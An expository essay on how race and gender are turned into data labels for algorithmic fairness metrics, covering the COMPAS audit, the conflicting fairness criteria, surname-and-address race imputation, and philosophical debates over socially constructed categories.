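# Race and gender as variables in fairness metrics, and what they teach about formalizing harm and user intent

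## How race and gender become variables in a fairness metric

A fairness metric is a number that compares an algorithm's decisions or errors across groups of people. Researchers, auditors and journalists use these metrics to check whether software that scores job applicants, borrowers or criminal defendants treats Black and white people alike, for example. To compute one, someone must first sort people into groups, which in practice means giving each person one label in a column of data. Critics from sociology, law and philosophy object that these labels present race and gender as fixed traits of individuals, although institutions and social practice have shaped both.

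The best-known case concerns COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe (now Equivant) that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their later arrests. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* reports that among defendants who were not arrested again within two years, 45 percent of the Black defendants had a medium or high risk score, against 23 percent of the white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 48 percent of the white defendants had a low score, against 28 percent of the Black defendants. ProPublica called this bias. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* objected that these statistics ignored the two groups' different base rates, meaning the share of each group that reoffends. ProPublica's own counts gave some support to this objection.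 Of the defendants with a medium or high score, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants reoffended, so these scores indicated roughly the same risk for both groups.

COMPAS bases its score on answers to 137 questions, and ProPublica noted that race is not one of them. Race entered only with ProPublica's audit, which used the records of the Broward County Sheriff's Office. These labelled defendants Black, white, Hispanic, Asian, Native American or Other. It is unclear how the county chose each person's label. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020) reports that Jeff Larson of ProPublica said he did not know. The categories resemble those in the US census, except that they count Hispanic as a race and have no label for Pacific Islanders. Police records elsewhere take race from the person's own answer,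 state files or an officer's impression, and the sociologist Pamela Oliver told Hanna and her colleagues that a person's recorded race can differ between records within a single jurisdiction.

### From a concept to a column

Social scientists separate a concept from the procedure that measures it. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) argue in *Measurement and Fairness* that computer scientists often treat the two as the same. Socioeconomic status, for example, can't be observed directly, so measuring it requires an operationalization, a rule such as "use last month's income" that turns the concept into recorded values. Every such rule rests on assumptions, even for height. Someone has to decide whether shoes count and whether standing height is the right quantity for a person who uses a wheelchair. If the figures come from dating websites, the error also varies with gender, because men overstate their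 height more often than women do, and by more.

The Broward County sheriff's staff operationalized race when they filled in the form, which produced six labels. An analyst then has to turn those labels into the variable that the formulas use, usually written A and called the protected attribute. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) kept only the defendants recorded as African-American or Caucasian, which left 6,150 of the 7,214 people in ProPublica's error tables and excluded the other 1,064, about 15 percent, from the comparison.

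Fairness analyses still commonly reduce a population to two groups. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues, 2026) reports that the literature generally assumes two groups and two outcomes and forces other data into that shape. The paper also distinguishes the legal category from its representation in the data, which may be missing, inferred or a proxy. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias but does not specify a metric.

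The formula for a fairness metric uses only the recorded values of race or gender. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls a metric "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the protected attribute A, the true outcome and the prediction. The paper's point is that such a metric ignores how the algorithm reached its prediction, but it also ignores how anyone decided the value of A. It treats a clerk's guess the same as a defendant's considered answer if both are recorded as the same value.

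### Three metrics on one table

Let A be 0 for people in one group and 1 for people in the other. Let Y be 1 if a person is arrested again and 0 if not, and let Ŷ be 1 if the algorithm rates the person high-risk and 0 if not. The counts below are invented.

| Group | High-risk, rearrested | High-risk, not rearrested | Low-risk, rearrested | Low-risk, not rearrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
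| A = 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| A = 0 | 15 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 100 |

**Demographic parity** holds when the algorithm gives the high-risk rating to the same share of each group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0)$$

Here the shares are 50/100 and 25/100, so it fails. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes how practitioners normally then compare one number with a fixed threshold. One such threshold is the "four-fifths rule" of US employment guidelines, under which the worse-off group should get the good outcome at least 80 percent as often as the other group. If a low-risk rating is the good outcome, the rates are 50 and 75 percent and their ratio is 0.67, well below the required 0.80.

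**Equalized odds**, the criterion that Hardt and his co-authors proposed, compares only people whose actual outcome was the same. For y = 0 and for y = 1,

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y)$$

Among people who were not rearrested, the algorithm wrongly rated 20 of 60 as high-risk in the first group (33 percent) and 10 of 70 in the second (14 percent). Among people who were rearrested, it correctly rated 30 of 40 as high-risk in the first group (75 percent) and 15 of 30 in the second (50 percent). Both halves of the condition fail, in the same direction that ProPublica reported for COMPAS.

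**Calibration** holds when a given score S goes with the same risk in either group. For every score s,

$$\Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=1) = \Pr(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=0)$$

The table has only two scores, "high" and "low". Among people rated high, 30 of 50 in one group and 15 of 25 in the other were rearrested, which is 60 percent in each. Among people rated low, 10 of 50 and 15 of 75 were rearrested, or 20 percent in each, so calibration holds exactly. Northpointe's defence relied on predictive parity, a narrower version of calibration that covers only the people rated high.

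So one table of predictions passes one test and fails two, and no cleverer algorithm would remove the conflict between calibration and equalized odds. Chouldechova shows why with an identity that links a group's base rate p, its false positive rate (FPR), its false negative rate (FNR) and its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

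If two groups have the same PPV but different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates cannot both match unless the ratings produce no false positives. In the invented table the base rates are 40 and 30 percent. In the Broward data they were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, so ProPublica and the company could both be right about their numbers. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a more general result for scores with many values. A calibrated score can have equal averages across groups for both reoffenders and non-reoffenders only if the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect.

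A base rate, though, depends on how somebody filled in two columns, Y and A. Y has had some scrutiny. COMPAS research counts arrests rather than crimes, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a mistake in how ProPublica assembled its sample. Correcting it lowers the overall two-year recidivism rate from 45.1 to 36.2 percent, though the false positive and false negative rates barely change. Checking A is harder because one would first have to define what the label is supposed to record.

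The choice of attribute also matters, since the same risk score is roughly calibrated by race but badly calibrated by gender. ProPublica found that among people rated high-risk, 47.5 percent of women reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2 percent of men.

### What "socially constructed" means

Critics of the column usually start from the claim that race and gender are socially constructed. As Hanna and colleagues explain it, this means that history, institutions and political power created or shaped the categories, and could have shaped them differently. Constructed things can still be real, as money is, though people often misread the claim as denying this. Race affects where people live, whom the police stop and how long people live. Constructionists can also accept that skin colour and ancestry are physical facts, and they need not reject science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of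 Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* describes philosophers who accept constructionist findings but reject the anti-scientific conclusions that some writers draw from them.

*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two claims that the phrase covers. A category is causally constructed when its members have their typical features partly because people classify them that way. For example, if taxi drivers pass by people they take to be Black, that classification makes trouble getting a taxi a common experience of the group. A category is constitutively constructed when membership itself consists partly in social facts. Tenancy is an example, because without lease law people could still live in flats but would not be tenants.

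The philosopher Sally Haslanger's *Gender and Race* (2000) proposes a definition of "woman" for use in feminist and antiracist inquiry. Someone is a woman if and only if others systematically subordinate her in some respect (economic, political, legal or social) and mark her out for this treatment by bodily features, observed or imagined, that they take as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. This makes gender constitutively constructed, because subordination is part of what being a woman is, and also causally constructed, because people's classification of her body explains why she is subordinate. It also implies that a woman whom nobody subordinates is not a woman in this sense. Many readers will find that unacceptable in an account of the everyday word, but it is less of an objection to a term meant for studying subordination.

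The meaning of the variable A depends on whether race is causally or constitutively constructed. If race is only causally constructed, a label can record something about the person, such as ancestry and appearance, and the social part is what happens to that person afterwards. If race is constitutively constructed, the label stands for a person's position among other people, and it is a mistake to list it beside age and height as though it were the same kind of attribute. This matters especially for causal definitions of fairness, which depend on what an algorithm would have decided if the person's race, and nothing else, had been different.

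### Several things under one label

"Gender" in a dataset can mean at least four things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Metaphysics* uses "male" and "female" for sex, a matter of primary and secondary sex characteristics, and "man" and "woman" for gender, "the social meaning of sex". The same encyclopedia's *Social Ontology* lists possible answers to what makes someone a member of a gender. Besides physical characteristics, they include how others treat a person, what that person believes and what others believe, which correspond to gender as social position, gender identity and perceived gender. For most people all four match, so a dataset can use a single column for a long time before anyone notices the ambiguity. They differ for a transgender woman whose old records say "male" and whom strangers take for a woman. An employer who screens by first name acts on perceived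 gender, while a payroll file may hold legal sex. ProPublica's write-up calls its variable gender and sorts the defendants into male and female.

Race divides in a similar way. Hanna and her co-authors adapt a list by the sociologist Wendy Roth that includes the identity a person would give in an open question, the box the same person ticks on a form, the race others observe, the race a person believes others see, and physical appearance such as skin colour. Self-identification is a sensible measure for a study of voting. Observed race is usually better for studying discrimination, since landlords and police officers act on what they see or hear. If the Broward labels came from officers' impressions, the audit compared people whom officers saw as Black with people whom officers saw as white. If they came from the defendants' own answers, it compared people who described themselves as Black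 with people who described themselves as white. Readers cannot tell from the published error rates which comparison was made.

Philosophers disagree about how far these categories are socially constructed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Race* reports a consensus that races do not have their own biological essences, but little agreement beyond that. Kwame Anthony Appiah, in his earlier work, and Naomi Zack conclude that races do not exist. Michael Root treats race as an institution of a particular society, so a person who counts as Black in the United States may not count as Black in Brazil. Joshua Glasgow replies that race is not a social kind, because we can imagine every social practice around it disappearing while people still differ in visible traits. Among constructionists, "thin" accounts base a person's race on appearance and ancestry alone, while "thick" accounts add social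 facts such as housing and employment. Thick accounts seem to imply that people could change race by moving house. Mossé and colleagues reply that no single social feature need be enough to determine race, and that thin accounts have trouble with people who pass as members of another race. Someone may also hold a constitutive view of gender and a thin view of race, so the case against the column has to be made separately for each category.

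### The formalism trap

The complaint about race and gender is an instance of a more general one. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) call it the formalism trap, because a mathematical definition of a social concept can leave out parts of its meaning. They name three such parts for fairness and discrimination.

Discrimination is procedural, meaning that it depends on how a decision was made as well as on the outcome. An employer who fires someone because of race breaks the law, while one who fires the same person for another reason may not. Even the four-fifths rule is only a first step. The employer may then show that a test is related to the job and necessary to the business, and the worker may respond by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refused. The ratio of 0.67 computed above would therefore be enough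 to start this process but not to decide the case. Discrimination is also contextual, because people draw distinctions all the time and we can only tell which are wrongful if we know the society. Finally, it is contestable. Courts, legislatures and movements keep changing what counts as discrimination, so anyone who fixes a definition in code takes a side in that dispute.

Selbst and his co-authors apply this criticism to the word "fairness". Jacobs and Wallach use measurement theory to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that disputes over fairness formulas are really disputes over values, and that the mathematics makes them harder for affected people to follow. Hanna and her co-authors apply the criticism to the groups themselves. They argue that group metrics put races into a mathematically comparable form and so treat them as interchangeable. The formulas do have this symmetry. If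 the labels 0 and 1 are swapped throughout the table, every equation above holds or fails as before, although the history of Black and white Americans is far from symmetrical.

But every measurement leaves things out, so omission alone cannot be the fault. Dignum and Dobbe (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, point out that abstraction is a general principle of sociotechnical systems, the combinations of people, institutions and machines that the critics want engineers to study. Selbst and his co-authors do not reject mathematical definitions, but they want designers to consider whose problem a definition solves. To fault a metric, critics therefore have to identify something that the formula drops and that would have changed the verdict.

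Two questions remain. The first is what the variable A distorts when it stands in for race or gender, and whether the distortion is large enough to matter. The second is whether the same criticism applies to variables for harm and user intent. These concepts are also contested, and researchers write formal definitions of them in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with what people intend or value.

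## The view that fixed categories are needed to detect discrimination

The simplest argument for keeping the variable A in the data is that nobody can compute the metrics above without it. If the Broward County sheriff had kept no record of race, the COMPAS scores would have been the same, but ProPublica could not have compared the scores of Black and white defendants. Removing a label from the data does not stop landlords, police officers or algorithms from treating people differently by race, and it makes the difference in treatment harder to find.

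The argument does not depend on race being natural. In *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints*, Osoba, He and colleagues (2026) describe a system LinkedIn uses to look for racial disparities in its rankings. They accept that race is socially constructed and measure it because racial inequality is real. An employer can reject applicants whose names he thinks of as Black without having a theory of race, and an auditor who wants to catch him has to sort the applicants roughly as he does.

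The categories do have to stay the same across the figures being compared. If an audit counted Hispanic applicants as white one year and separately the next, the gap between white and Black applicants could change even if the employer's practices had not. But this is a much weaker requirement than that the categories describe permanent traits. The US Office of Management and Budget, which sets the racial categories for federal statistics, revised them in 2024. It added "Middle Eastern or North African" and merged the questions about race and Hispanic origin, and federal agencies have until March 2029 to switch.

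Anti-discrimination law also relies on a fixed list. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, for example, bars US lenders from discriminating by race, color, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, among other grounds. An auditor could measure a finer trait, such as skin tone, but a borrower who sues would still have to connect the result to a ground on the list.

### When the law forbids the question

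The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements this act through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars lenders from asking applicants about their race, color, religion, national origin or sex, which makes it harder for a prejudiced lender to discriminate on purpose. Exceptions cover home mortgages (for which lenders have to ask), some small-business loans, and lenders' tests of their own compliance. A company that makes car loans therefore usually has no record of its customers' race, so neither it nor a regulator can directly check its interest rates for racial gaps.

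The legal use of such a check has also changed. Regulation B used to include an "effects test", which could make a lending practice illegal for its unequal effects, even unintended ones, unless the lender could justify the practice. The CFPB removed this test in a final rule issued on April 22, 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not make lenders liable for unequal effects alone. The National Fair Housing Alliance's complaint in *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) argues that this contradicts fifty years of consistent legal authority. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule, which took effect on July 21, and that the two sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027.

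For now, a racial gap in interest rates is no longer enough for a claim under Regulation B. It may still help to show that a lender discriminated on purpose. Race and sex remain on the statute's list, and the bureau's summary of the new rule mentions no change to the ban on asking applicants about them. The new rule weakens the legal argument for the variable A but not the practical one, since a lender or researcher still needs the labels to know whether a gap exists.

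France goes further than the United States in avoiding racial classification. Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, explain that France, like many other European countries, neither collects racial statistics nor defines racial categories, as part of a policy of race-blindness. Some researchers there therefore use a cruder substitute, the country where a person's parents were born. This can work for the children of immigrants, but a Black woman whose parents both come from Paris would count as having no foreign background, even if landlords turn her away because of her colour.

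### Estimating race from a surname and an address

When labels are missing, analysts often fill them in with estimates and use these to measure disparities in the aggregate. This is called imputation. The best-known method for race in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which Marc Elliott and colleagues proposed in 2009. The CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* (2014) describes how the bureau applied it to borrowers:

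1. Look up the borrower's surname in a census table of 151,671 names. The table gives the share of people with each name who report each of six racial and ethnic categories. For example, 73 percent of people called Smith report being non-Hispanic white, so every Smith starts with a probability of 0.73 of being white.
2. Find the census area that contains the borrower's address, usually a block group, which is a small neighbourhood.
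3. For each category, calculate what share of all US adults in that category live in that area.
4. Multiply the surname figure by the place figure for each category, then rescale the six results so that they add up to 1.

In symbols, the last step is Bayes' theorem:

$$P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}, \text{place}) = \frac{P(\text{race} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid \text{race})}{\sum_{r} P(r \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{place} \mid r)}$$

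In an invented country with two groups, G and H, 70 percent of people with a certain surname belong to G and 30 percent to H. A certain neighbourhood is home to 1 in every 100,000 members of G and 4 in every 100,000 members of H. For someone with that surname who lives there, multiplying the surname share by the neighbourhood rate gives 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for G and 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 for H. Dividing each by their sum, 1.9, gives probabilities of 0.37 for G and 0.63 for H. The surname alone suggests G, but adding the address makes H more likely.

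Even with the ratio of 1 to 4, the neighbourhood can have as many members of G as of H. If G has 40 million members and H has 10 million, 400 of each live there. The address is still evidence for H, because H makes up half of the neighbourhood but only a fifth of the country.

The multiplication is correct only if surname and place are independent within each group. Osoba and colleagues think they probably are not. For instance, people of Vietnamese and Indian descent both count as Asian in the US categories, but they have different surnames and often live in different places.

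An analyst doesn't have to assign the person in the example to either group. If $p_{ij}$ is the estimated probability that person i belongs to group j, and $f_i$ is the outcome of interest, such as an interest rate, the average for group j is

$$\mu_j = \frac{\sum_i p_{ij} f_i}{\sum_i p_{ij}}$$

If this person pays 6 percent interest on a car loan, that rate counts towards G's average with a weight of 0.37 and towards H's with a weight of 0.63.

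The CFPB tested the method on 190,435 mortgage applications for which it also had the applicants' reported race. The method worked well for the four largest groups. In a random pair of one Black applicant and one applicant who wasn't Black, it gave the Black applicant the higher probability of being Black 95 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for Native American and for multiracial applicants was only 68 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. For these two groups, the correlation between estimated and reported race was close to zero (0.06 and 0.05, respectively).

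The same data show why the bureau keeps the probabilities. Some analysts instead use a cut-off and assign people to a group if their estimated probability of belonging to it is at least 80 percent. This would have counted 8,314 applicants as Hispanic, although 11,073 had reported being Hispanic. It would have missed 3,843 of those 11,073 and wrongly included 1,084 other people.

### Car loans and LinkedIn

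Dong and Wang write that the CFPB used imputation in 2013 to detect racial disparities in auto lending. That December, the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered the lender Ally to pay $80 million in damages and $18 million in penalties. The agencies had concluded that more than 235,000 African-American, Hispanic, Asian and Pacific Islander borrowers paid higher interest rates because of Ally's pricing system. Ally said it did not believe there was measurable discrimination by its dealers.

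The industry also attacked the estimates. The trade magazine F&I and Showroom reported on a study by the consultancy CRA, done for a lenders' association, which tested BISG on mortgage data. It found that with an 80 percent cut-off the method identified African-American borrowers correctly less than a quarter of the time. The bureau used no cut-off, so this finding matters little here. The study also found that BISG inflated the gap in interest paid by African-Americans by 87 percent, which is more serious because a regulator that orders compensation needs to know the size of a gap as well as its direction. Such inflation can happen if, for example, everyone in a mostly Black neighbourhood pays more, because the high rates of its white residents then count partly towards the Black average. Dong and Wang point out that the companies and politicians who called the bureau's method invalid also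 wanted to curb the bureau's powers. This is a good reason to check the 87 percent figure, but it doesn't make the figure wrong.

LinkedIn also lacks race data for most of its US members, but for a different reason. Its survey about race is voluntary, and only about 6 percent of them have answered it. Those members differ from the ones who have not, so Osoba and colleagues combined the survey answers with BISG estimates. They did not want the company to keep a list of members' names and races, so they divided the work between two teams.

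The fairness team holds the race probabilities, and the product team holds the rankings and outcomes. Before they start, software changes 5.26 percent of the survey answers at random, so that nobody can be certain what a particular member answered. Each team then encrypts its data, and they match their records using scrambled member numbers, which they then delete. The fairness team multiplies the encrypted outcomes by the race probabilities and adds up the products, which the encryption scheme allows without revealing any individual outcome. The product team decrypts only the group results.

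In tests on artificial data with known answers, the encrypted calculation came within 0.0003 of the correct value, so encryption does not make the calculation inaccurate. The race estimates have a separate error. Osoba and colleagues checked them against the survey and describe them as informative but imperfect. In one sample, they estimate that 23.3 percent of white members and 21.9 percent of Black members hold senior jobs. An earlier analysis of survey respondents alone had found 34.6 and 33.4 percent. The white share is higher by a similar amount in both analyses, but the levels are far apart because the survey respondents are not typical.

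The company has published results for two systems. For one that ranks members, it grouped Black, Hispanic and Native American members together, compared them with everyone else, and found no unfair ranking in the top six positions. For one that recommends items to members, it found no significant difference in recommendation quality among six groups.

This is only weak evidence that the systems are fair. Members whose names and addresses fit several groups count towards all of them, which tends to pull the group averages together and hide real gaps. The confidence intervals don't account for errors in the race estimates. LinkedIn also reports a disparity only when the groups' intervals do not overlap, although intervals can overlap even when the difference between the groups is statistically significant.

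### Illegitimate labels and valid measurements

More accurate estimates would not remove one objection to imputing gender. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes argues that software that assigns people a gender without their consent can never include transgender people, and calls a trans-inclusive version "a contradiction in terms". Keyes also warns that someone could use such software to police bathrooms. Morgan Klaus Scheuerman and colleagues (2019) examined commercial face-analysis services and concluded that these services reduce gender to how a person presents. They also observed that simple image classifiers ignore captions in which people state their gender. Many researchers still use predicted gender to find bias against women.

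Dong and Wang think both sides are right because they are answering different questions. One question is whether a classification is legitimate, meaning that it deserves authority over the people it classifies. By their criterion, a gender prediction is illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they conclude that every gender prediction does this to some degree. A wrong guess insults the person, and even a correct one presumes that an outsider can read gender from a face or a name. Predictions also reinforce norms about how men and women should look, and most use labels that leave out nonbinary people. People make such guesses too, but they can argue with each other about them, whereas a program keeps the same dividing line between men and women until its developer changes it.

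The other question is about validity, or whether a measurement captures the intended concept. If a dictatorship accurately identified members of a minority in order to persecute them, its labels would be valid but illegitimate.

Dong and Wang also borrow a distinction from the writer Julia Serano. *Traditional sexism* targets women and femininity, while *oppositional sexism* targets people who do not conform to gender norms, including transgender and nonbinary people. A trans woman may face both at once. Traditional sexism often depends on perceived gender, so a man who harasses women in the street may also harass a nonbinary person he takes for a woman. Classifying this person as a woman would capture the reason for the harassment even though it misstates their identity.

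Their examples from employment show how the two questions come apart:

| Label | Valid for measuring | Invalid for measuring |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported gender identity (legitimate) | Wage differences | Discrimination by online recruiters |
| Perceived gender, imputed from online photos (illegitimate) | Discrimination by online recruiters | Wage differences |

The entries for recruiters are convincing, since recruiters who look at photos also guess race and gender. The entries for wages are less convincing, because a manager who underpays women also acts on perceived gender. A study of that behaviour might need the second label more than the first.

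Dong and Wang discuss three uses of imputation. The easiest to defend is auditing image generators, for example by counting how many pictures of doctors look like men. These pictures show no real person who could be misgendered, and the figures in them have only a perceived gender, but the labels still reinforce norms.

Studies of screen time in films are harder to justify. They label real actors, often from the face alone, while audiences also notice voices and how characters address each other. One study used the label "androgynous" both for scenes with several genders and for cases where the model was uncertain. Dong and Wang suggest that identifying the actors and consulting their biographies would probably be more valid, if researchers can deal with the ethical problems of face recognition.

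The third use is guessing gender from first names, for instance to count how many scientific authors are women. Dong and Wang find nothing that makes this less illegitimate, since the people being classified cannot contest the guess. The method can be valid if the researcher claims only to measure how a particular audience reads a name. For example, Juan is a man's name in Spanish, but the same spelling can represent a character common in Chinese women's names.

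They would permit imputation only when it helps against discrimination in a way no other reasonable method can and researchers keep the harm as small as possible. A researcher should look for self-reported data first, and the audit should have a realistic chance of leading to action. The label should be narrow, such as "gender as recruiters perceive it from a CV", and the training data should match it, which here would mean asking recruiters how they read the names instead of relying on the sex recorded at birth. Clothing and hairstyle are better inputs than facial structure, because people have more control over them. Results should cover groups, never individuals, and use probabilities without a cut-off, as the CFPB did.

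An illegitimate label can therefore give a valid measurement if it matches what the discriminating person or system responds to. BISG meets this condition only roughly in car lending, because it estimates the race that people report to the census, whereas a dealer responds to the race he sees. Reported and perceived race agree for many borrowers, but the bureau's test could not measure how often, because it compared BISG's estimates only with reported race.

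Even a valid measurement can leave people out. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications under women's names and 100 under men's, and invites 20 of the first group and 30 of the second to interviews. Four applicants with women's names say in their applications that they are nonbinary, and the employer rejects them for that reason. An audit by first name correctly shows a lower interview rate for people with women's names, 20 percent against 30. But it counts the four rejections as bias against women and gives no figure for nonbinary applicants. More data would not help, because the label has no nonbinary category. Dong and Wang accept that software which recognised nonconforming appearance might detect some oppositional sexism, but they want researchers to develop other ways to detect it.

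Imputed race has similar gaps. The CFPB had to drop 12 percent of its original mortgage sample, nearly always because the surname was not in the census table. LinkedIn leaves out residents of some states because of local privacy laws. It estimates that 22.4 percent of its Native American members hold senior jobs. But if BISG identifies these members as poorly as it identified Native American mortgage applicants, most of the weight in that average comes from people who are not Native American.

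Asking people directly would avoid many of these errors, but only if the form includes the right categories. On May 1, 2026, the CFPB issued a final rule on the data lenders collect about small businesses. It removed the detailed racial and ethnic categories and the question of whether a business has LGBTQIA+ owners. If a lender turned away gay owners, or treated Vietnamese owners worse than Indian ones, nobody could detect this from the data the rule requires.

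## The view that race is a social structure and not a personal attribute

Dong and Wang would accept a racial label that matches what the person discriminating responds to. Hanna and colleagues think even such a label can mislead, because recording one value per person makes race look like a personal attribute. In their view, race consists of relations between people, which institutions such as courts, schools and censuses maintain.

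A person's race can therefore change with place, as Root's example of Brazil showed. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, notes that Aboriginal Australians count as Black in Australia but would not in the United States. A developer who reuses an Australian dataset elsewhere may therefore misread the label "Black".

Hanna and colleagues worry that readers will look for causes in the wrong place. If a hospital reports that race affects survival, some readers will suspect the patients' bodies or habits, when the cause may be that Black patients live further from a good clinic. Public health researchers have increasingly responded by studying the effects of racism instead of race, but the older approach persists. *Recommendations to improve race identification in health records* describes a 2023 review that screened 894 articles in the American Journal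 of Epidemiology and found that most of the studies treated race as a biological variable or as a confounder, which researchers adjust for so that it does not distort another result.

As an example of a better approach, Hanna and colleagues cite Rashida Richardson's work on predictive policing, software that forecasts crime from police records. In nine of the 13 US jurisdictions that she and her colleagues examined, the software took in records from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices. The origin of these records is reason to doubt the forecasts, even without a fairness metric.

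### Racial formation

The sociologists Michael Omi and Howard Winant use the term "racial formation" for the way political conflict creates and changes racial categories. This happens through "racial projects," each of which is both an interpretation of what a race is and an attempt to distribute resources along racial lines.

US citizenship law helped define who counted as white. An act of 1790 let only "free white persons" become naturalised citizens, so courts had to decide who qualified. Benthall and Haynes (2018) recount how they did so in *Racial categories in machine learning*. In 1922 the Supreme Court turned down Takao Ozawa, a Japanese man, ruling that he was not Caucasian. In 1923 it turned down Bhagat Singh Thind, who came from Punjab, ruling that he was Caucasian but not white. Congress removed the racial restriction in 1952.

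Racial projects can also be anti-racist. The civil rights laws of the 1960s reused categories that earlier governments had used for segregation, and the census then counted people in those categories partly to enforce the laws. Hanna and colleagues conclude that turning race into a variable for a fairness metric is a racial project too. An admissions quota clearly fits Omi and Winant's definition, but an audit that only measures a gap fits it less well, at least until someone uses the result to change who gets jobs or loans.

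### Which measure suits which question

Wendy Roth's list of the things "race" can mean also pairs each one with the questions it can help answer. Hanna and colleagues adapt it roughly as follows:

| Dimension | How researchers measure it | Suitable for studying |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Open question | Voting, attitudes, social networks |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population change, disease rates |
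| Observed race, at first sight | Interviewer's first impression | Racial profiling, discrimination in public places |
| Observed race, after interaction | Interviewer's judgment after hearing, for example, an accent or surname | Discrimination in jobs and housing |
| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Physical appearance | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, economic gaps |

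They leave out ancestry, which Roth includes, because geneticists and sociologists have criticised using "race" to mean genetic ancestry. But ancestry is hard to avoid altogether. As Benthall and Haynes note, the US census defines Black people by their descent from "any of the black racial groups of Africa", and people often treat ancestry as the truth behind someone's appearance.

The table is only a starting point. Howell and Emerson, whose study Hanna and colleagues cite, compared five ways of measuring race and found that the results about inequality differed with each. Self-identified race in five categories explained the most variation in income, housing and health, although going by the table, observed race would be the measure to use for at least income and housing.

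### Looping effects

Unlike rocks, people can change in response to being classified. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect. An institution defines a kind of person, people who learn of the category start to treat its members or themselves differently, and the members change in response. The category then no longer describes them as well, and the institution may have to revise it.

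The US census went through such a loop. After the Supreme Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, some interracial parents wanted their children to have a mixed-race identity. They objected to the existing categories and pressed institutions to recognise that identity, which led the census to let people mark more than one race from 2000.

Some evidence also suggests that individuals move between racial categories. Aliya Saperstein and Andrew Penner found that Americans' recorded race shifted after events such as going to prison or receiving welfare. Hanna and colleagues take this to mean that race is a result of inequality as well as a cause of it. Critics replied that Saperstein and Penner had mistaken measurement error for real change, since a box ticked wrongly in one year looks the same as a change of race. Benthall and Haynes report both sides and add a similar finding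 from Hungary, where people of mixed descent were more likely to identify as Roma when in economic hardship.

If the effect is real, it can distort a fairness metric. Suppose the police arrest 20 of 100 people recorded as white and 20 of 100 recorded as Black, and clerks then re-record five of the arrested white people as Black. The data now show arrest rates of 16 percent (15 of 95) and 24 percent (25 of 105), although the police arrested both groups at the same rate. An auditor could avoid this error by using labels from before the arrest, so looping is a reason to date the labels but not necessarily to abandon them. Benthall and Haynes recommend storing every racial label with a note of who assigned it, when, and under what circumstances. Mickel offers a form for this purpose, the CIRCSheet, on which developers explain why they chose their categories and how people were assigned to them.

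### What fairness researchers write down

Most fairness papers have recorded much less than this. *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature* (Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs, 2023) examined 60 papers that mention race, all from the 2018 to 2020 meetings of FAccT, a leading conference on algorithmic fairness. Of these, 36 made race a formal variable, but 12 of those did not specify the races. The other 24 used 14 different sets of categories between them. Eleven compared only Black and white people, eight used more than two races, and none used the exact categories of the US census.

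Only 13 of the 60 papers gave a reason for their choice. Of the 24 with specific categories, three said how they handled multiracial people: one labelled them "mixed", one put them under "other" and one excluded them. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues had no data on sensitive features, so they used the first two-valued column in their dataset as a substitute. That may be enough to check that an algorithm runs, but the result provides no evidence about race.

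Abdu and colleagues accept that different settings may call for different categories, but they object that readers usually cannot tell why an author chose a particular set. A researcher could even pick the set that makes a disparity disappear. Their count is limited because one author did all the coding and the sample covers only the first three years of one conference.

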